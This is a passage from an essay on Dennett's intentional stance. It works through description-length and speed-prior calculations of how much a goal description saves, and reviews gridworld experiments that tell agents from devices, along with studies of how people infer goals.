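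McAllister also criticises a stricter definition that Ross published with James Ladyman in 2007, which disqualifies a pattern if a more economical one yields the same predictions. He reads it as allowing at most one real pattern in any set of data. On that reading, Jones and Brown could not both be right, and he sees no reason to believe that the world contains only one structure for each set of data.

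### Does something in the brain have to match?

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, agreed that we predict one another extremely well by attributing beliefs. But he held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them, like sentences written in a "language of thought". The pattern we see in each other's behaviour would then be a noisy view of a clean pattern in the brain, much as the dots in frame A are a noisy view of the squares in Dennett's program.

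Dennett replied with frames in which the bars emerged from the process instead of being its starting point. His program scattered black dots most thickly around five positions, thinning out gradually on either side. It then repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random on the frame and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. This produced sharp-edged bars, and it is usually still sensible to describe the result as bar code. Dennett suspects that beliefs get their sharp edges in a similar way, because we put them into words and words are distinct from one another. Evolution can also produce rational behaviour without writing down the rules of reason, just as it produced birds' wings without writing down the principles of aerodynamics.

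In *True Believers* Dennett expected some version of Fodor's language of thought to prove correct, if one interpreted the idea loosely enough. But he argued that the pattern in behaviour is already confirmed, and that doubts about a matching pattern in the brain are no reason to doubt it. Fodor's demand is therefore compatible with premises 1 to 5 but not with premise 6, that successful prediction is all there is to having beliefs. Adopting it would make the theory less liberal, since a clam presumably has no sentences in its head, but would risk chauvinism towards any creature that thinks in some other format.

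### Engel: "pattern" is too weak

In *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (1995), the French philosopher Pascal Engel thinks that Dennett relies too heavily on the word "pattern". He starts from John Haugeland's question of whether the V that birds fly in is a property of the flock or of the way we look at it. We can see a man's profile in a cloud, but nobody thinks that the cloud has a profile in the way that it has a temperature. Engel doesn't press this point, because Chaitin's test concerns the data and not any particular observer.

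Engel raises a different objection. A telephone receiver turns an electric current into sound, and a law connects the two. If the pattern of Ella's beliefs reflects something physical in her, then presumably laws connect the pattern with that physical thing as well. But Dennett brought in patterns partly to avoid reducing beliefs to brain states, and such laws would invite the reduction. If there are no such laws, it looks like a coincidence that her beliefs fit her movements so well. Engel also asks what causes her to act. If her brain is enough to move her arm, her beliefs seem to play no part in causing the movement.

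Dennett's answer on causes is an example. A "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd than the same sign in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's colour or lettering makes less difference than changing what people take it to mean. For Dennett, a difference that we can test by varying one thing at a time is a causal power, even without a strict law behind it. Engel finds this too easy, and the example doesn't explain why the pattern of beliefs and the physical events keep matching. His complaint weakens premise 5 as an account of what makes beliefs real, and therefore weakens premise 6. It doesn't affect premise 3, since we can measure how well attributing a goal predicts behaviour without knowing why it does.

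### The machine that looks everything up

Block challenged premise 6 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its builders have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. It talks as sensibly as a person does. Block held that the machine has no intelligence, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote the list. But the intentional stance predicts its replies as well as it predicts ours, so by premise 6 the machine has beliefs and goals in the fullest sense.

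Dennett does not discuss this machine in *True Believers*, but his remarks there on "combinatorial explosion" suggest a reply. Adding even ten per cent more inputs to a system, or more words for it to recognise, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. If a conversation has 100 points at which it could sensibly continue in ten ways, the machine's list has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever encounter Block's machine. A brain is finite and small, so it must produce its behaviour by some more compact method. Dennett can therefore say that his test, though based only on behaviour, "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer".

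This reply protects premise 6 only as a rule of thumb about things we could actually come across. Dennett presents the premise as a statement of what having beliefs consists in, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. Premise 3 is unaffected, because an observer who treats the machine as a sensible conversationalist does learn something about its next line, and the only other way to predict that line is to consult a list larger than the universe.

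Most lists of rules are short. A simple thermostat follows only two, on below 20 degrees and off otherwise, and anyone who knows them can predict what it will do without asking what it wants.

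## What does a goal description save, length or computing time?

A thermostat's two rules are so short that no goal could save much over them. For a system with longer rules we have to count, and the count has two parts: the bits it takes to state a description, and the bits it then takes to transmit the data to somebody who has that description. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a paper on machine learning, the total for a description θ is

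*L*(θ) − log₂ *Q*θ(data),

where *L*(θ) is the length of the description and *Q*θ(data) is the probability that it gives to the data. The sender looks for the description with the smallest total. A longer description therefore wins only if it shortens the data by more than its own extra length. Statisticians call this search the minimum description length principle. In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the plain two-part version goes by the name "crude" and needs refining for practical use, but it is enough to show what a goal can save.

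### A mouse at a thousand forks

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork in a maze 1,000 times and turns left or right each time. A woman wants to send her friend a record of the turns. Both have a map of the maze and know where the cheese was on each occasion, so she has to send only the turns. If she lists them one by one, she needs 1,000 bits.

She could instead begin by saying that the mouse wants to reach the cheese by the shortest route. Suppose she and her friend have agreed on a numbered list of about a million (2²⁰) goals, so naming one takes 20 bits. The friend works out the best turn for that goal at each fork. The mouse takes the best turn 90 per cent of the time, and she marks each turn as expected or unexpected. The marks are like tosses of the biased coin and take 0.469 bits each, so the total is 20 + 469 = 489 bits.

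If the friend doesn't know how often the mouse errs, both of them can start from even odds and revise their estimate after every turn, which adds about 5 bits to this record. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* calls a code that learns as it goes "prequential". With such a code, the sender never has to transmit the error rate.

The sender could also invent a goal that fits every turn, as the observer of the wall clock did. On this description, the mouse wants to turn left, then right, then right again, and so on to the end of the record. She has no exceptions to mark, but stating the goal means listing all 1,000 turns, which takes about 1,000 bits, so she saves nothing. A goal copied from simple behaviour can be short, but then the plain description is short too, as with the lectern that stays put.

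The mouse may also have a rival description of this kind. Suppose the reflex rule "turn towards the stronger smell of cheese" also takes 20 bits to state and predicts 90 per cent of the turns. Describing the turns with this rule then takes 489 bits, the same as with the goal, so the goal has no predictive payoff over the rule, even if the two mispredict different turns.

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for the turns | Total |
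|---|---|---|---|
| None (a list of the turns) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Goal copied from the turns | about 1,000 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Goal of reaching the cheese, right 90% of the time | 20 | 469 | 489 |
| Reflex rule, right 90% of the time | 20 | 469 | 489 |
| Longer reflex rule, right 95% of the time | 100 | 286 | 386 |

The longer rule might also depend on which way the mouse turned last time. It takes 80 more bits to state than the goal but saves about 0.18 bits per turn, so its total is smaller after about 440 turns. Over the whole record, the goal's payoff against the longer rule is −103 bits. But over the first 100 turns, the goal takes only 67 bits and the longer rule takes 129, so an observer who stopped there would conclude that the goal describes the mouse best.

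### What counts as a left turn?

Anyone can see when a mouse turns left, but with other systems an observer first has to decide which physical states count as which moves, and a clever enough choice can turn anything into a cheese-seeker. Suppose a rock warms up in the sun and passes through 1,000 different temperatures. The observer writes a dictionary in which 14.02 degrees counts as a left turn and 14.03 degrees as a right turn, and she picks each entry so that the rock always takes the shortest route. If the dictionary's length isn't counted, the goal description takes 20 bits and saves far more length for the rock than for the mouse. But each of the 1,000 entries takes at least one bit to specify, so the total is at least 1,020 bits, which is longer than a list of the turns.

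This is the problem behind Tyler Millhouse's warning about complex interpretations. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) argues that if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation that finds it there. A Santa Fe Institute summary of his paper uses brain imaging as an example. Scientists have to interpret their measurements to map brain activity, and the interpretation can add activity that never occurred. In one well-known demonstration, researchers scanned a dead salmon and their results showed apparent brain activity.

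Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life also needs a dictionary, to translate gliders into moves, but the observer has to state it only once. A chess move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so a list of 4,032 pairs covers nearly every move, and the list doesn't grow as more games are played. The rock's dictionary needs a new entry for every new temperature. With a long enough record, a goal description therefore shortens the two-part code for the chess player but not for the rock.

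### A rival that contains the goal

The reflex rule tied with the goal because it happened to be equally short and equally accurate. If we allow every possible program as a rival description, something close to a tie is guaranteed. The argument goes as follows:

1. The observer states a goal in *g* bits.
2. To get predictions from it, she needs a planner, which is a procedure that takes a goal and a situation and computes the best action.
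3. Somebody can write the planner as a computer program. Call its length *P* bits.
4. The instruction "run this planner on this goal" is then itself a program, about *P* + *g* bits long. It makes the same predictions as the goal and errs on the same occasions.
5. So the best program is never more than about *P* bits longer than the goal description, however long the record.

Suppose the planner takes 5,000 bits, or about 600 characters of code. The goal description then saves at most 5,000 bits compared with the best program, whether it covers a thousand choices or a billion, so the saving per choice shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows.

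Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) met this problem in *Agents and Devices* when they tried to turn Dennett's stances into a calculation. They compare describing a system as an agent, by the goal it pursues, with describing it as a device, by stating directly how its outputs depend on its inputs. They first consider every computable device. Some of these devices contain an "interpreter" for agents, so describing a system as an agent can save no more than the interpreter's length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives the general result as a theorem that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that on any data they are at most a fixed number of bits longer than any other two-part code.

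A fixed number of bits can still be large. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" even odds before they see any behaviour, so each bit of payoff doubles the odds in favour of "agent". A payoff of 10 bits makes the odds about a thousand to one, and 5,000 bits would convince anyone. But *P* depends on the programming language. It is a few bits in a language with a built-in command for finding the best action, and may be thousands in a language without one. The payoff over all programs would then depend more on the language than on the mouse.

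Excluding programs that contain a goal, on the grounds that they are only the intentional description in another notation, would require knowing when a program contains a goal, which the test was supposed to help us find out. This is easy to tell for a chess program that stores a value for each piece and searches for the move that wins the most material. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which is a harder case because it plays at a high level even without looking ahead and consists mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

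Restricting the rivals by their form is safer. Suppose the mouse lives on a grid of ten cells by ten, the cheese can be in any other cell, and the mouse can step in four directions. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 situations. A table with one step for each takes 19,800 bits, while the goal still takes 20. On a grid of twenty by twenty, the table grows to 319,200 bits and the goal stays the same length. So the payoff against tables rises with the variety of situations in which the goal predicts well, provided that the record covers enough of them to need the whole table. But any short rule, such as "always step towards the smell", also has a huge payoff against tables. To learn that a system has goals, not just regular habits, we need rivals that can express regular habits briefly. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues used simple reactions to what is directly in front of the system as the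 rivals.

### Counting the time

AlphaGo suggests another way to get a larger payoff. Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is much simpler to state than the list of numbers. By the argument above, a program that searches the whole game for a winning move is also short. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so nobody could ever finish running it.

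Dennett usually had computing time in mind when he praised the intentional stance. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that he will duck. To predict it from the physical stance, you would have to trace the light from the brick to his eye and then the chemical signals from the optic nerve to the motor nerves. Dennett grants that we should trust the physical prediction whenever it conflicts with the intentional one, but adds that it usually takes far too much computation to make.

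To include time in the count, we can start from a scheme due to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction. It gives a program of length *L* the weight 2^(−*L*), which is the chance that *L* tosses of a fair coin would spell out that program. Running time makes no difference to the weight. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior", which gives less weight to data that take long to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it and proposed a variant. If we write the weights as costs in bits, for a program of length *L* that runs for *t* steps, they are:

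| Scheme | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff | *L* |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2*L* + log₂ *t* (up to a constant) |
| Filan, Hutter and Leike's speed prior | *L* + log₂ *t* |

Both speed priors penalize a program by one more bit each time its running time doubles. Orseau and colleagues expect this to greatly weaken the fixed limit on the payoff, because a device that contains a planner is now also penalized for the time the planner takes to run. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Tracing Dennett's chess player cell by cell takes about 10¹⁸ steps, which add only 60 bits, and even 10¹⁷⁰ steps add only 565. Since a record twice as long takes about twice as long to compute, doubling the record adds just one bit. The payoff can now grow without limit, but extremely slowly.

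There is no principled way to decide how many bits a step of computing should count for, so we could make the payoff as large or as small as we liked by changing that number. Counting each step as a full bit, for example, would make the payoff grow faster, in proportion to the length of the record.

Orseau and colleagues noticed that their scheme makes slow devices look like agents. The observer finds an agent's best action with the Bellman equation, a standard formula that adds the reward of the next step to the value of the best continuation. The scheme doesn't count this calculation against the agent description, but it does penalize devices for their running time. Suppose a 200-bit program runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. Described as a device, it scores 240 bits under the variant of Filan and colleagues, 200 for the program and 40 for the running time. Described as an agent whose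 goal is "do what this program does", it might score only 210, because stating the goal takes the program plus a few extra bits and the running time isn't counted.

Orseau and colleagues propose penalizing agents to compensate. Their example is to count each bit of a goal twice, by giving a goal of length ℓ the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The copied goal then takes 420 bits, 180 more than the device. The cheese goal rises only from 20 bits to 40, so the change mostly hurts long goals, and copied goals are usually long. But doubling isn't always enough. Under Schmidhuber's version the device takes 2 × 200 + 40 = 440 bits, so the copied goal is still shorter by 20. (All these figures are invented, but the same thing happens for any program that runs long enough.) The size of the penalty needed therefore depends on which speed prior the observer has chosen.

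If we count the planning time on both sides, which is a more natural repair, the agent description and the program that contains the planner take equally long, so their times cancel and the payoff is again at most *P* bits. Counting time therefore produces a larger payoff only if the observer's planning is counted as taking no time, or less time than the program's.

There is a good reason to allow the discount for human observers. We can predict that someone will duck without writing a planner, because our brains can already work out what a sensible person would do. But someone who can't play chess gets no help from being told that the computer wants checkmate. The time a goal description saves therefore depends partly on the observer, and Orseau and colleagues suggest that one could use a prior that reflects her computing limits and background knowledge.

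None of the three schemes in the table is practical to compute, either. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time to compute and theirs at most doubly exponential time, while Solomonoff's is not computable. Getting a number requires choosing a short list of rivals and computing the payoff over those.

### An observer who could compute everything

If goal descriptions help us predict partly because of our limits, that part of the benefit should vanish for an observer who has none. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett. Suppose Martians understood us as thoroughly as engineers understand thermostats. By tracking the particles on Wall Street, they could predict days ahead what ink marks would appear as the closing Dow Jones average, without attributing beliefs to anyone. From their point of view, it seems, we would have no beliefs or goals.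 Our having them would then be a fact about observers with limited minds rather than about us.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the order with quite different movements, or another person could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Similarly, Dennett says, someone who doesn't realise that various devices could fit a spark plug's socket and do the same job hasn't understood the engine.

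Dennett then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict the same events. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a great many other things, such as that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knew nothing about the junction, and Dennett says her success would look like magic to the Martian.

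When Dennett gave this as a lecture in Oxford, an audience member objected that the Martian could include the human in his physics, and so would have foreseen her prediction. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled, because her prediction would come out of his calculations word by word, as if on a Ouija board. He would have no idea how a machine that lacked so much of the relevant information had produced a true sentence about the car.

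Dennett also admits that his story has a flaw. The Martian is betting against the human, so he must already regard her as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett uses this to argue that no intelligent being can do entirely without the intentional stance, because creatures that observe, theorise and communicate have to apply it at least to themselves.

The stockbroker is Dennett's strongest example because it doesn't depend on the Martians being surprised. If they computed what the market would do after each of a million ways of placing the order, they would get a million nearly identical results, and the shortest description of those results would include an order for 500 shares. By Dennett's criterion, this makes the pattern real whether or not the Martians care about short descriptions.

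But a pattern can be real without giving every observer a predictive payoff. The Martians already predict every movement, so the broker's goals can't make their predictions more accurate, and they don't need the computing time the goals would save. Dennett therefore has to give up the idea that a goal description counts only if it helps whoever happens to be looking. He can say instead that it counts if it would help an observer with a stated amount of computing time. Whether it would is a fact that the Martians and the rest of us could agree on, so the payoff is objective, but its size depends on the time limit. With no limit, the payoff is a fixed number of bits.

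### Bad at finding cheese, or good at avoiding it?

So far the sender has assumed that the mouse wants the cheese and sometimes makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether simplicity justifies dividing behavior into goals and mistakes in this way. They were concerned with machines that would learn what people want by watching what they do, although people's mistakes are often systematic.

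They split a policy into a planner and a reward function. The reward function specifies what the system wants, and the planner turns it into behaviour and contains all the system's irrationality. The observer knows the whole policy and has to find the right pair. She can't do this from behaviour alone, because any reward function fits any policy if the planner is odd enough. For example, the planner may ignore the reward and just produce the policy.

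One would hope that a preference for simple explanations excludes such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and they find three trivial pairs that are always among the simplest. Applied to the mouse, they are:

1. The mouse wants nothing, and its planner makes these turns whatever it wants.
2. The mouse wants to make exactly these turns, and it always takes the best action.
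3. The mouse wants not to make exactly these turns, and it always takes the worst action.

Each of these pairs consists of the policy plus a few fixed instructions. Any other pair that fits must also contain enough information to produce the policy, because a planner and a reward function together produce it. So no pair can be shorter than these by more than a fixed number of bits. The same bound applies to the goal's predictive payoff. The pair in which the mouse wants nothing describes it as a device.

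Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any pair that fits has an opposite of nearly the same length, with the reward reversed and the planner reversed to match. In the two-part code, for example, suppose the observer says that the mouse wants to take the longer way at every fork but errs 90 per cent of the time. At a fork with two branches, this predicts the same turns, with the same probabilities, as saying that it wants the shorter way and errs 10 per cent of the time. Both descriptions are 489 bits long. Orseau and colleagues treat all error rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so their method couldn't tell these goals apart either in a maze with only two-way forks.

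Counting computing time doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann tried adding the running time, or its logarithm, to the description length. The planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the policy does, so it still gets one of the lowest totals. Others had suggested to them that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, which excludes all three trivial pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could divide the situations into two groups and use a different trivial pair in each.

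They also conjecture that the explanation we would find sensible is longer than the trivial ones. A sensible account of a person has to include, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay, and why the effect seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgments of rationality that vary between cultures, between people, and even in one person on different occasions. They make clear that these reasons don't prove the conjecture. But the result about opposite pairs doesn't depend on it, and that result is enough to show that we can't work out what a system wants by choosing the shortest explanation.

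This undermines the attribution of a particular goal, but the whole description still saves the sender 511 bits on the mouse's turns, however she divides them into wants and mistakes. To choose between the opposite goals, she needs an extra rule, such as that a system gets things right more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules "normative assumptions" and think people must share them, because we often agree about who is being irrational. Dennett's rules for choosing beliefs and desires beforehand are assumptions of this kind. He can therefore reject the description of the mouse as hopeless at avoiding cheese, but not on the grounds that it fails to predict what the mouse does.

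Armstrong and Mindermann do suggest looking for an agent's goal in its decision procedure. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he does have them. She calls in both cases but reaches that decision by different steps, and someone who could read her decision procedure might see whether it starts from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. They could do this only if they knew which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob.

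## Can recorded behaviour tell an agent from a device?

To quantify Dennett's test, an observer has to list the goals an agent might have and the rival explanations of its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues did this in a small simulated grid, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four fixed balloons of different colours. The experimenter can steer the triangle along any path. From the map and the record of moves, an observer then computes the probability that the triangle is an agent heading for one of the balloons rather than a device reacting to its surroundings.

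### Two ways of guessing the next move

A device in this world responds only to the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four colours) and the direction of its last move. That gives 24 situations. A device that never varies has one fixed move for each, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, about 280 trillion. Orseau and colleagues also allow noisy devices, which sometimes depart from their rule.

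The observer doesn't know which device she may be watching, so she predicts with a mixture, which is a weighted average of all the devices' forecasts that gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Here she can calculate it by counting. If the triangle has been in a situation *n* times and made a particular move on *k* of them, that move gets probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4). The first time the triangle meets a wall while moving up, each of the four moves gets ¼. If it turns left, left gets 2/5 the next time, and if it keeps turning left, 3/6 and then 4/7.

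For agents, she averages over four goals, one per balloon, with equal weights at the start. She uses the map to find the best moves for each goal, which are those on a shortest route to its balloon. An agent takes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, its error rate. She doesn't know the error rate either, so she starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If *k* of the first *n* moves were best for a goal, the next one will be best for it with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which she divides equally among the best moves.

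Each mixture gives a probability to the whole path. Call these *A* for the agents and *D* for the devices. If she thinks "agent" and "device" equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Her verdict depends only on the ratio of *A* to *D*. Since log₂(*A*/*D*) is the number of bits that the goal descriptions save over the device descriptions, her verdict is the predictive payoff in another form.

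### Six paths

Orseau and colleagues report the logarithmic loss of each mixture in nats. The last column below converts the gap between them into bits.

| Path | Device loss (nats) | Agent loss (nats) | Payoff of the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | −28.1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | −36.7 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 9.9 |
| Detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 16.6 |
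| Switching goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 49.3 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | −3.6 |

On the straight run, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, or 9.9 bits, which makes the odds about 940 to one that the triangle is an agent.

Guessing uniformly among four moves gives a loss of 1.386 nats per move, or 34.66 over the 25 moves of the circling path. The device mixture's loss is about half that. The agent mixture does worse than guessing, because circling is a poor way to reach any balloon.

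More surprisingly, the triangle still counts as an agent on the detour, where it takes 66 moves to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and its payoff is larger than on the straight run. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the clumsy route. But this also means that the payoff measures how much evidence the path contains, not how well a system pursues its goal, and a long, clumsy path can contain more evidence than a short, perfect one.

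On the random path, both mixtures lose more than blind guessing would (138.63 nats over 100 moves). The observer still gives "device" a probability of 0.92, because she allows only two possibilities and the device mixture loses less than the agent mixture. This is tolerable, since a system that moves at random can pass for a very noisy device, but the 0.92 doesn't mean that she has found a rule in its moves.

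Not all the printed figures agree. Beside each pair of losses, Orseau and colleagues give the negative logarithm of the probability of the less likely description, which should nearly equal the difference between the losses unless that difference is small. For circling they print 19.40, but the losses differ by 19.47. The error is probably in the device's loss. A triangle that circles through four open cells for 25 moves meets one situation seven times and three others six times each. The counting rule gives the device a loss of 18.08 nats for those moves, and subtracting that from the agent's loss of 37.48 gives 19.40.

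The mismatch for wall-following is much bigger. The losses of 20.09 and 45.55 differ by 25.46, but the difference printed beside them is 17.24, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The verdict is "device" either way, with odds of about 30 million to one if the difference is 17.24 and 110 billion to one if it is 25.46.

Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe the wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls, but they think the temptation passes once one sees the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their calculation doesn't test that description, because avoiding walls is not among its four goals. It would very probably have favoured the rule even if that goal had been included. A wish to avoid walls rules out one of the four moves when there is a wall in front and none elsewhere, while the rule always specifies a single move.

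### A triangle that changes its mind

On the switching path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, this is very bad navigation, and the agent mixture has a loss of 92.14 nats, compared with 64.49 for the device. The observer would conclude, at odds of about a trillion to one, that the triangle was a device. If agents may change their goals, the agent mixture's loss falls to 30.30 nats, and the odds are about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

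However, an observer who lets goals change must penalise each change. With balloons in several directions, almost any move brings the triangle closer to one of them. Without a penalty, she could describe almost any path as a series of sensible moves towards changing goals, and the description would be trivial.

Orseau and colleagues take from data compression a penalty for allowing an agent to change its goal. At step *t*, the agent keeps its goal with probability *t*/(*t* + 1) and may change it with probability 1/(*t* + 1). If the agent never changes its goal in 60 moves, the penalty is log₂ 61, or about 6 bits. A change at step 20 adds about 4.4 bits for the unlikely event and 2 bits to specify which of the four goals comes next. These penalties are small compared with the 89 bits that allowing changes saves on this path.

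The comparison included no such option for devices. A fair comparison would include a device that replaced its rule halfway, for a similar penalty, because it might also predict this path better. It would have to make up 49 bits to tie.

### How people guess goals

Orseau and colleagues took the idea of changing goals from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a study of human judgement. Inverse planning means working backwards from someone's actions to the goal that would have led a roughly rational planner to take them. Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether people do something like this when they watch others.

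In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The film stopped at various points, and they rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and rated how likely the dot was to have been pursuing each goal at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw where a dot had gone before and predicted its route from a new starting point.

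Baker and colleagues then computed the same ratings from four models. Three assume that the dot plans its route and usually makes good moves, but they differ in whether it has one fixed goal, a goal that can change, or a final goal with a stop on the way. The fourth assumes that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

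| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move model does nearly as well as the planning model in the first experiment, because on most paths the dot moves straight towards its goal and all four models agree. But when the dot went round a wall that had a gap leading to B, people gave B a low rating. They seem to have reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path left them undecided between A and B. A model that uses only the last move can't distinguish the two cases.

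The model that allowed for a stop on the way did best on future routes. If a dot passed through the same out-of-the-way point from several different starts, people expected it to pass through that point from a new start too. This is the kind of payoff Dennett had in mind, since attributing a goal lets an observer predict behaviour in a situation she has not yet seen.

But none of these people had to decide whether the dot was an agent, because Baker and colleagues told them that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. Baker and colleagues were still working on a model that would distinguish goal-directed motion from other motion. Its upper level chooses between intentional, inanimate and "animate but non-intentional" explanations, and its lower level chooses a particular explanation of that type. Orseau and colleagues built a calculation with this structure, and say that comparing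 its results with people's judgements would be informative.

The nearest human test is *Mental inference*, in which participants watched short videos of a moving figure and had to infer what it could represent in its mind. After a few seconds they could do this accurately. The paper models their inference as a Bayesian choice between models of different kinds of mind, so it doesn't test whether people can tell a mind from a mechanism.

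Agreement with people's judgements would be weak evidence for the method. Baker and colleagues cite work in which adults described moving shapes in mental terms even after being told not to. If the shapes follow a simple rule, a measure of predictive payoff ought not to count them as agents, even if people describe them in mental terms.

Inverse planning also matches human judgement less well outside simple mazes. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) found that perfect inverse planning departs from human inference when there are many ways to reach a goal, and that a model in which people favour predictable plans fits better. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Tenenbaum and Shu, 2026), inverse planning matched people's judgements of animated scenes only when it included a physics simulation. An observer's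 success in inferring goals therefore depends partly on how well she models the world the agent acts in.

### What the lists leave out

Orseau and colleagues gave their observer the correct map, and in the experiments the agent knows it too. If the triangle took the detour because it believed that a corridor was blocked, the method could only count those moves as errors. Orseau and colleagues' general framework does allow an agent that is uncertain about its surroundings and learns. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) went further in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, where they modelled people's judgements by inferring what someone believes, wants and can see from how he moves. Each addition lets the observer explain more real agents, but also brings her closer to being able to rationalise any behaviour.

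The devices are also weak, because they respond to the next cell and cannot sense where the balloons are. If they could sense the direction of the magenta balloon, "step towards magenta" would be a device, and on open ground it would predict as well as the goal of reaching magenta. The goal would predict better only where walls force the triangle to turn away from the balloon in order to reach it. So part of the 9.9 bits on the straight run comes from the devices lacking a sense that many simple machines have.

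McGregor and colleagues object that a method of this type starts from well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they question whether it can tell the two apart even in principle. The objection does limit what the observer can conclude. She learns that four models of a balloon-seeker predict a path better than a certain family of reflex models, and she has to argue separately that these are sensible models to compare. The comparison is still informative, because the triangle could have failed it, and did on three of the six paths.

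Orseau and colleagues accept much of this. They call their definition of agency relative and the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which proposes a related method and tests it in environments more complex than small gridworlds, takes the intentional stance to imply roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, though Dennett would not have put it that way. Two observers who agree on the lists and the starting odds must compute the same probability from the same path, so any disagreement about the probability comes from the choice of lists or starting odds.

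### A Go player made of numbers

Besides the triangle, Orseau and colleagues discuss some cases informally. A thrown stone may "want to reach the ground", but that goal doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally short to state. Their strongest example for the intentional stance is AlphaGo's policy network, whose goal is far shorter to state than its weights, the numbers that determine its moves. Yet the network is entirely reactive, so its mechanism is that of a device.

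Suppose, with invented figures, that the network has a million 32-bit weights and a typical position has 200 legal moves, so listing a move takes 7.6 bits. Suppose also that an observer who plays well and assumes the network wants to win can cut this to 3 bits. Someone with the weights needs no bits for the moves but 32 million to state the weights. The weights give the shorter total only after nearly 11 million moves, or more than 100,000 games at 100 moves a game.

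Orseau and colleagues couldn't have run their algorithm on Go, because the observer has to compute the best move from every position. This is possible in their gridworld but not in Go. The observer could use a strong Go program in place of the best player, but she would then partly be measuring how closely the network's style resembles that program's.

A fixed error rate would also serve her badly in Go, because it counts a slightly inferior move and a blunder that loses the game as the same mistake. Baker and colleagues avoid this in their mazes by making better moves more probable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also avoids a fixed error rate by deriving the probabilities of moves from the principle of maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as a given level of success allows.

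## How much better than chance does a goal predict a system's choices?

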